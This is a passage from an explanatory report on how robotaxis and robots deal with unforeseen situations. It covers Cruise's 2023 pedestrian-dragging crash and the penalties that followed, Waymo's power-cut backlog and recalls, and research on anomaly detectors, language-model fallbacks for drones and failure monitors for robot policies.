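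Exponent faulted the car for dragging the pedestrian, because an alert driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, judging the taxi as a highly capable robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian and as an ordinary human driver when it fails to avoid her. He also argues that a robotaxi must still respond sensibly when another driver behaves badly, because bad driving is a normal part of traffic.

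### What a fallback takes for granted

A pullover is supposed to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, the route to the kerb is clear, the steering works, and the map shows where the road ends. All of these are less certain after a collision, because sensors may be damaged or blocked and the people nearby are no longer moving as the software predicts.

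As with Ariane's shutdown rule, which relied on a healthy backup, Cruise's pullover still ran after an unforeseen event had made its assumptions false.

Staying put is not always right either, because it depends on assumptions, mainly that other traffic can avoid the car and that help can reach it.

| Situation | Stop in place | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Person under the car | Avoids further injury from the car's movement | Drags or crushes the person |
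| Live motorway lane | Following traffic may hit the car | Safer if there is a clear shoulder and the car can still steer |
| Railway crossing | A train may hit the car | Helps only if the new position is off the tracks |

A driver approaching a stationary car on a motorway at 30 metres a second would travel 60 to 90 metres in the two to three seconds before responding, then another 64 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver first notices the car from 100 metres away, braking alone will not prevent a crash. It is therefore worth some risk for the stationary car to pull over, even if it is damaged.

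On a railway crossing, the edge of the road may be as dangerous as the middle because the tracks run across both. The car has to drive forwards or backwards until it is clear of them. Neither a standard pullover nor an emergency stop guarantees this, so a designer would need to prepare another fallback.

These situations can also occur together. If someone is trapped under a car on a motorway, moving the car may kill them and leaving it there exposes them to traffic. Neither option is safe, so the car needs to warn approaching drivers and get people to close the road. In San Francisco, there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the collision. A bystander called two minutes after the collision.

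Designers can list the conditions each fallback depends on and have the car check them before it acts. For a pullover after a collision, Koopman would require the car to have established the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. If it has not, it should stay still and wait briefly for remote assistance. In a city lane, a wait of ten or twenty seconds usually does little harm. On a motorway or a railway crossing it may be fatal, so the rule has to depend on where the car is. The car usually gets that information from a map, and Cruise's map was wrong about the edge of a lane.

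San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have responded by choosing a fallback that made its cars move quickly, although the published reports do not confirm it.

### The recall and the suspension

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023 and told the federal government that, with its new collision-detection software, the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise did not say in the filing whether the update also makes a car wait for remote assistance or check for people underneath. A better test for side collisions would fix the known failure but leave the other assumptions behind the pullover unchecked.

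California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the company could still test with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet.

The suspension concerned both the car's behavior and what the company had disclosed. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version they had used, but concluded that they had played or tried to play the full one, probably over a poor internet connection.

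More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings, yet those who briefed the DMV did not mention it. They had planned to let the video "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found no proof of intent to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators.

Cruise later admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

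Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise also had to pay $1.5 million because its one-day and ten-day crash reports had left out the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The pedestrian reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

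### The end of the robotaxi programme

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the technical team to personal vehicles. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reported that GM had by then invested more than $10 billion in Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, rather than the collision. However, the suspension had kept Cruise from carrying paying passengers in its home city while its rivals expanded.

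Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, reports that GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expects the company's work on personal self-driving cars to lead back to robotaxis.

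## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: when many cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Some robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions, asked remote staff to confirm that they could cross, and waited for an answer. Cruise's taxi had moved before anyone replied to its request for help. Waymo's staff received requests faster than they could answer them, and stationary cars blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

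### The power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. In some cases, the car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer before moving.

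This worked for several hours. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The serious trouble began in the late afternoon. The table combines Waymo's times with those in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

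| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
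| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company at first declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released these figures three weeks later and notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

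SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

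### How the backlog grows

Each dark traffic signal was a known unknown. Waymo's engineers knew that signals fail, wrote software to handle such failures, and added remote confirmation as a fallback for doubtful cases. They had not prepared for hundreds of cars using that fallback on the same evening.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, they keep up, and a car rarely waits long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute:

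backlog after 30 minutes = (30 − 20) × 30 = 300 requests

A car that requests help at that moment has 300 requests ahead of it and waits 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes. If arrivals then drop back to 15 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only five a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may help to explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars still on the road had to return to base, and some were already in the queue.

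The staff can fall behind even if each car does not ask for help very often. If 829 cars are on the road together and make 15 requests a minute in total, each car asks about once every 55 minutes. If each car asks once every 28 minutes, the staff fall behind.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. That can be plenty when each request takes seconds and requests come at different times. A power cut makes many cars request help at once, much as one oversized number stopped both of Ariane's navigation units. Ten times as many agents would have solved the problem, but nearly all of them would have been idle on an ordinary day.

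### Unusual but foreseeable

Waymo called the circumstances "a novel challenge", but Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, calls them "unusual – but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure".

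Smith and Koopman make the stronger argument. Waymo explains in its blog post that it introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was now "refining them to match our current scale". The company therefore knew that power cuts lead to requests, and it knew how many cars and agents it had. Somebody could have predicted the backlog from those facts, so it was probably closer to what Simpson calls an unknown known than to an unknown unknown.

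There had been a warning about the hotline too. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Under the industry standard SAE J3016, a level 4 automated driving system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that drives on safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for advice is at level 4. If it just stops in traffic where a human driver would not, it is arguably at level 3. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

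Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. The company's account supports the last of these. Smith adds that the order of the answers mattered because robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A car that has received its answer still cannot move while the car blocking it is waiting for one.

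### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut. Its product director told a city hearing that cars in the region then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If half of the 30 requests a minute in the invented queue are about dark traffic lights, this change brings requests back down to 15 a minute, and the same staff can cope.

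Staff also receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the invented queue, that delay produces a backlog of 550 requests and a wait of more than 27 minutes. If staff act after 10 minutes, the backlog is 100 requests and the wait is five minutes.

Both changes apply only to dark traffic signals. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with rubble, leaning power lines or crowds in the road, and marking a power cut would not help with those. A more general alert would be triggered by a sudden increase in requests of any kind and would keep more cars out of the area. The cars also need a fallback that works without a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

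SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo's representatives would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when capacity would increase.

### When the remote adviser is wrong

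Remote agents answer specific questions, and the car can reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. A separate team in the United States can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need such help, so outsiders cannot calculate how close any of them is to its limit. All seven also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report contrasts these assurances with an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

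A car asks for advice because its software could not settle a question, so the software may also be unable to judge the answer well. It can check the advice against what its sensors measure directly, for instance by rejecting a route into a solid object, but it cannot easily check the answer to the original question, such as whether the bus ahead is still loading children.

### School buses, floods and hand signals

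Manufacturers' recall filings with NHTSA describe several other failures. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

Waymo's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down and kept going, although the road was impassable. The car had in effect followed the rule to slow down when something is unclear, but it needed to stop.

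Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain of 3,791 vehicles to keep them away from places and weather in which they were likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. When it filed on 6 May, the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled cars over how they respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes what may be the same collision, in Austin in May. The car stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, moved off, and collided with another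 car at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury.

The Waymo car apparently did not store the officer's last signal after losing sight of the officer, whereas a human driver would remember it. Uber's software similarly discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Closed freeway lanes

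The longest series of failures happened in freeway roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first part of the series. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

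According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in roadworks. It also let remote staff do more to help cars that had driven into roadworks. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update.

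The incursions started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The 6 November update concerned hand signals at junctions, so the incidents on 9 November do not show that it failed.

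In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. It drove briefly on the hard shoulder until the police blocked that too.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems.

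Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) puts the total at 15 areas.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for hand signals and another, numbered 26E086, for closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but the higher figure is more likely to be right. The lower one matches the earlier roadworks filing, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, whereas the November recalls include the sixth. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a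 remedy for closed lanes, and its cars stayed off freeways in the meantime.

### Did the cars have software for these events?

In most of these cases, the cars had a programmed response to what they met, but it was wrong or did not run.

| Event | What happened | State of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Cars waited for answers that came late | Present, but relied on staff who were overloaded |
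| School bus, September 2025 | Car slowed, then left too early | Present but wrong |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car detected the water and drove in slowly | Present but wrong |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the signs | Probably present but not triggered |
| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Cars missed the roadworks or put other hazards first | Not triggered, wrong, or both |
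| Hidden police officer | Car followed directions, then stopped following them | Present but wrong |
| Police slowing traffic on a freeway | Car tried to overtake | Possibly missing |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Cars entered and kept driving | Not yet clear |

The police manoeuvre is the event most likely to have had no handler. The software may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle and tried to pass it. But highway police use such manoeuvres routinely, so an engineer who asked them how they control traffic would have heard about them.

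A missing handler requires a wider search for hazards, while a handler that exists but does not run requires better recognition or a general response to uncertainty. Waymo's rule that a car should slow down when it *might* be in roadworks addresses the second problem, but it protects workers only if the software detects some sign of roadworks.

### Does repair after each incident converge?

Engineers who fix a fault after every incident hope that new incidents will become rarer. Whether incidents do become rarer depends on how fast the company expands and how often the fixes work.

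Suppose every city has 50 hazardous situations that occur nowhere else, and engineers eliminate half of the remaining ones each year. A company that stays in one city has 25 left after a year and about 12 after two. If it enters one new city a year instead, it has 75 after the first expansion and about 88 after the second. The total levels off near 100, where engineers eliminate 50 a year and each new city adds 50. If half of the repairs fail, it levels off near 200.

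The danger per mile can still fall. With ten cities and the same amount of driving in each, 100 unfixed situations are spread over ten times as many miles as the original 50. Cities also share most of their hazards, so a repair in Phoenix may help in Miami. But if rare events have the heavy tail described by Koopman and Wagner, there would be far more than 50 situations, and repairs would be much slower.

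Waymo is expanding quickly. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles, about a quarter of the number in the November 2026 recalls. The company told the senator's office in February that it served six major cities, so its service area had at least doubled by November. It also expanded onto freeways, where closures look different and cars reach them faster.

The repairs have a mixed record. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, put mitigations in place, and had to restrict it again in May. At least 13 cars drove into roadworks in the 38 days up to 18 May, and there were 11 incidents in the 40 days up to 9 November, after the June update. These counts are weak evidence that the update achieved little, because Waymo had more cars in the autumn and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Several cars can also drive into the same badly marked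 closure in one night. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell.

Waymo's school-bus update has done no better so far. NHTSA is investigating whether it failed, and most of the violations the agency is reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal.

Roadworks and school buses are found everywhere, and Waymo's engineers had already worked on both. The cars still had trouble because each hazard takes many forms, and a handler that passes its tests on one arrangement of cones may fail on another. The December changes have not yet been tested in another power cut of that size.

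Restricting the cars is the more reliable fix because it takes effect at once and does not require engineers to understand the cause. However, it works only for hazards that the company can locate in advance. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because freeways are on the map, but it cannot predict where a burst water main will flood a street on a dry day.

### The crash record

In its defence, Waymo states in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

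The method divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with a human rate. Serious injuries suit this comparison better than dents, because human drivers often do not report dents. The human miles should come from the same kinds of road, at the same times and in the same weather. For example, if Waymo withdraws its cars when floods are likely and people keep driving, the human rate includes a danger that Waymo's cars avoided.

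Serious crashes are also rare, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. Suppose Waymo's cars had three over a distance in which human drivers would have had 30. Three crashes would be consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 71% to 98%. Even 71% would be a large improvement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also reports that the company's cars crash less often than human drivers.

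The record provides little information about freeway roadworks if the cars have driven through few of them. It also includes only events that ended in a crash, so it omits the 11 closed-lane incidents and the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

An average per mile also does not distinguish isolated failures from simultaneous ones. Human drivers make more mistakes, but mostly independently of one another. Waymo's cars share their software and remote staff, so a power cut can leave hundreds of them waiting for the same few people to answer. A fleet could therefore have a lower crash rate than human drivers every month and still block a city's fire engines after an earthquake.

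## Robots that consult a language model about the unfamiliar

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had too few people to answer its cars' requests for advice. Researchers at Stanford University have tested drones that send such requests to a language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and answers in words. That text covers many hazards that a drone's designers never considered, but the model is slow and sometimes wrong. The drone therefore needs a faster way to detect that something is strange, and a safe way to fly until the answer arrives.

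### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

An out-of-distribution detector compares a robot's current observations with recordings of normal operation. A neural network first turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar observations get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings measures how different the observations are. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

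Suppose the delivery vehicle in the plant yard has stored the vector (1, 0) for an empty lane and (0.8, 0.6) for a lane with a forklift. The detector can multiply the vectors entry by entry, add the products and subtract the sum from 1. This gives the cosine distance between vectors of length 1. A new scene with the vector (0.6, 0.8) is closest to the forklift lane:

1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04

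Another scene, with the vector (0, 1), is also closest to the forklift lane, but at a distance of 0.4.

Engineers set the alarm threshold by measuring the distances of normal scenes that they kept out of the stored set. Suppose they have 20 such scenes, 15 with distances of 0.05 or less and the others with distances of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.15. If they set the threshold at the 95th percentile, 0.09, only one of the 20 exceeds it, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 5%. The scene at 0.04 passes and the scene at 0.4 raises an alarm.

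The true rate is probably higher, because the engineers used the same 20 scenes to set the threshold and to test it. If a new normal scene comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when ranked with the other 20. It exceeds 0.09 if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. To keep the expected rate below 5%, the engineers must raise the threshold to the largest held-out distance, 0.15, which gives a rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. This method is a simple case of conformal prediction.

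A false-alarm rate of 4.8% is still high for a working vehicle. If the vehicle checks a fresh scene every ten seconds, it will raise about 17 false alarms an hour. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 by this method requires at least 999 held-out scenes, and the vehicle will miss more strange objects because the threshold is higher.

### What a detector can miss

Every useful detector will miss some kinds of novelty. Its threshold determines which vectors raise an alarm, and a new kind of event may produce only vectors that do not. Recordings of normal operation cannot rule this out. A better network can change which vectors raise an alarm, but only a detector that always raises one is guaranteed to miss nothing. Any claim about how many novelties a detector will catch therefore depends on an assumption about what they look like.

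Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three ways an input can be unfamiliar to a learned component. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images. A third sign may appear in the training images, but the network may have failed to learn it because of how the engineers configured the training. A detector that measures distance from the training data will probably miss the third sign, since the data contain it.

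Unfamiliar scenes are also often harmless. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on simulated drives past oddities such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A detector that embedded the camera images directly caught 86% of the anomalies, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When its stored images came only from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%. The new roads looked different but were no more dangerous. The calculation with 21 places does not apply here, because the new scenes do not come from the same source as the held-out ones.

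Another version listed the objects in each scene and embedded the list, which leaves out most differences in appearance that are irrelevant to safety. When the lists were correct, this version caught 96% of the anomalies on the new routes. It also raised an alarm on 19% of normal scenes, so something else has to sort the dangerous anomalies from the harmless ones.

### AESOP: keeping several fallbacks open

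Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, uses a language model for this second step. Many times a second, a fast detector on the drone compares object lists with past experience. When the detector raises an alarm, the software sends a larger language model a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. The model either lets the drone carry on or picks a fallback.

The drone keeps moving in the meantime. At 2.5 metres a second, a drone that waits 1.5 seconds for an answer travels 3.75 metres, and may then be unable to reach the field. AESOP's planner prevents this by calculating several paths at every step, one to the drone's destination and one to each of several landing areas. It imposes two conditions on them:

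- The first command must be the same on every path. The drone therefore never takes a step from which it can no longer reach those landing areas.
- The paths to the landing areas must share all their commands for K steps, where K is the longest time the language model should need.

If uⁱₖ is the command at step k on the path to landing area i, the second condition is

uⁱₖ = uʲₖ for every pair of landing areas i and j, and every step k up to K

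After an alarm, the drone can fly the shared part before choosing a landing area. The table shows one simulated flight, in which K is 1.5 seconds and each planned path lasts 4 seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 2.5 s | The drone flies towards its destination while the planner keeps landing areas within reach |
| 2.5 s | The detector raises an alarm, and the software sends the scene and the available fallbacks to the language model |
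| 2.5 to 4.0 s | The drone flies the shared part of the paths, descending and slowing down |
| By 4.0 s | The answer arrives, and the drone either resumes its trip or takes the path to the chosen area |
| By 6.6 s | If the answer was to land, the drone is in that area |

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will stay within its physical limits and reach whichever landing area the language model picks. The proof assumes that at least one area is within reach at the start, that the answer arrives within K, that the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate, and that the drone can remain safely in a landing area.

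They then simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone reached the area chosen by the language model every time. An earlier planner that also kept fallbacks available but did not allow for the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a simple planner that looked for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. AESOP's 100% success rate was expected because the simulation met the assumptions of the proof. That rate does not measure whether the language model chose a good area.

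A separate test measured the models' choices using written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might encounter. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, selected a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so in 82% and 28%. Both models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better, but even a much lower error rate matters when an error means landing on a burning roof.

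Large models were less useful for the first step, detecting anomalies. On the air-taxi descriptions, a fast detector built on a small language model with 110 million parameters correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or anomalous, compared with 86% for GPT-4.

Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. Its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. On the drone's computer, recognising objects, computing the embedding and planning together took about 0.08 seconds. GPT-3.5, which the drone queried over the internet, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took almost 19. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds.

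When another drone was on the red box, the drone diverted to the blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to the holding zone. The detector's stored scenes included drones on the ground, but not on a landing box. In another flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm. The drone slowed down, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed on the red box as planned.

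### FORTRESS: finding new places to land

AESOP can only choose among landing areas that someone has already defined. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe FORTRESS, which finds the places itself and plans a path that avoids dangers on the way. It does the slow work before there is an emergency:

1. An engineer writes a general strategy, such as landing on "empty, horizontal building roofs".
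2. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, marks suitable roofs in the camera image. The software converts the marks to positions in space and stores them.
3. A language model lists the kinds of danger the drone might meet, such as people nearby or high temperature.
4. The software turns each danger into an embedding and measures its distance from descriptions of scenes known to be safe. This gives a separate threshold for each danger.

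After an alarm, the drone's object detectors describe what is near each point on a possible path. The software treats a point as unsafe if

threshold for the danger − distance between the description and the danger > 0

Suppose 95% of the safe descriptions lie at least 0.30 from "worker injury". If "ladder" lies at 0.35, the result is −0.05 and a robot may pass close to it. If "person on a ladder" lies at 0.22, the result is 0.08 and the robot keeps away. Unlike AESOP's detector, which raises an alarm when a scene is too far from normal experience, this test raises one when a scene is too close to a named danger, so it can ignore a strange but harmless object.

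The planner scores each path by its worst point, combining all the dangers and possible collisions, and looks for the path with the lowest score. If even that path is unsafe, it tries another roof or another strategy. In one simulation, the drone was going to land on the ground when a skydiver and a box descended towards the spot, so it replanned and landed on a building.

Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on invented scenes for boats and cars, and on a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe scenes the method flagged and the share of safe scenes it passed. Guessing would score 0.50. Each range covers three models.

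| Method | Boat | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with about 10 dangers | 0.72–0.97 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Similarity to the single word "safe" | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Asking a language model about each scene | 0.76–0.83 | 0.61–0.86 | 0.64–0.87 |

At its best, FORTRESS scores highest, but its results vary a lot with the embedding model, and no single embedding model was best on all three. On the four-legged robot, the best version missed 18% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. One of the language models flagged every unsafe scene, but also 30% of the safe ones.

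To test the complete system, Ganai and colleagues simulated a drone above a city where some roofs held people, fire engines, cars or traffic cones. FORTRESS reached a safe roof in more than 90% of cases. In the remaining cases, every roof had something unsafe on it. For comparison, the researchers adapted two earlier systems, AESOP and Safe-Lang, and gave both FORTRESS's method of finding roofs. The adapted AESOP avoided collisions but planned landings beside a fire engine or a rooftop party. The adapted Safe-Lang kept four metres away from every object it recognised, so it often found no path.

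On a real drone, marking the roofs took about 6 seconds, listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds depending on the language model, and setting the thresholds took another 4 or 5 seconds. After an alarm, checking a description took 0.01 seconds and planning a path took about 1.3 seconds. A roof stored earlier may no longer be empty, so the drone has to check for dangers again as it approaches. In the simulation it did this repeatedly, partly because the object detectors were less accurate from a distance.

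### Monitors for robots that run on learned policies

Drones like these have separate programs for recognising objects, planning and steering. Many newer robot arms instead run on a vision-language-action model, one large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the pen on the plate" and outputs movements. Such a network has no handlers that an engineer could inspect, so researchers add a monitor meant to detect when the robot is failing.

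*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's plans are consistent and whether the robot is making progress. Many policies predict several movements, carry out the first few and then predict again. The consistency check, STAC, compares the parts of successive plans that overlap. If a policy plans to move the gripper to 10, 12, 14 and 16 centimetres and carries out the first two movements, its next plan should begin near 14 and 16. If it begins with 9 and 5 instead, the two plans disagree by 8 centimetres on average, which suggests that the policy is behaving erratically. STAC can miss a robot that consistently repeats a useless movement, so a vision-language model also checks video of the robot for progress.

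STAC needs many sampled plans at each step, and a vision-language model may take seconds to respond, so later monitors are designed to avoid this computation and delay. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score runs from the policy's internal activity, using successful and failed runs but no labels for when a run went wrong. The training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in the successful runs. It also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the scores after it above those before it.

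Park and colleagues compared their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, with 12 others on simulated household tasks. They used conformal prediction to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, then averaged the results. The table shows balanced accuracy for two policies, OpenVLA and π₀. SAFE is an earlier classifier that gives every moment of a failed run the same label.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, familiar tasks | π₀, new tasks |
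|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 66.5% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 49.0% |
| Distance from known runs | 67.0% | 51.3% | 78.8% | 63.4% |
| SAFE (better version) | 82.3% | 77.5% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

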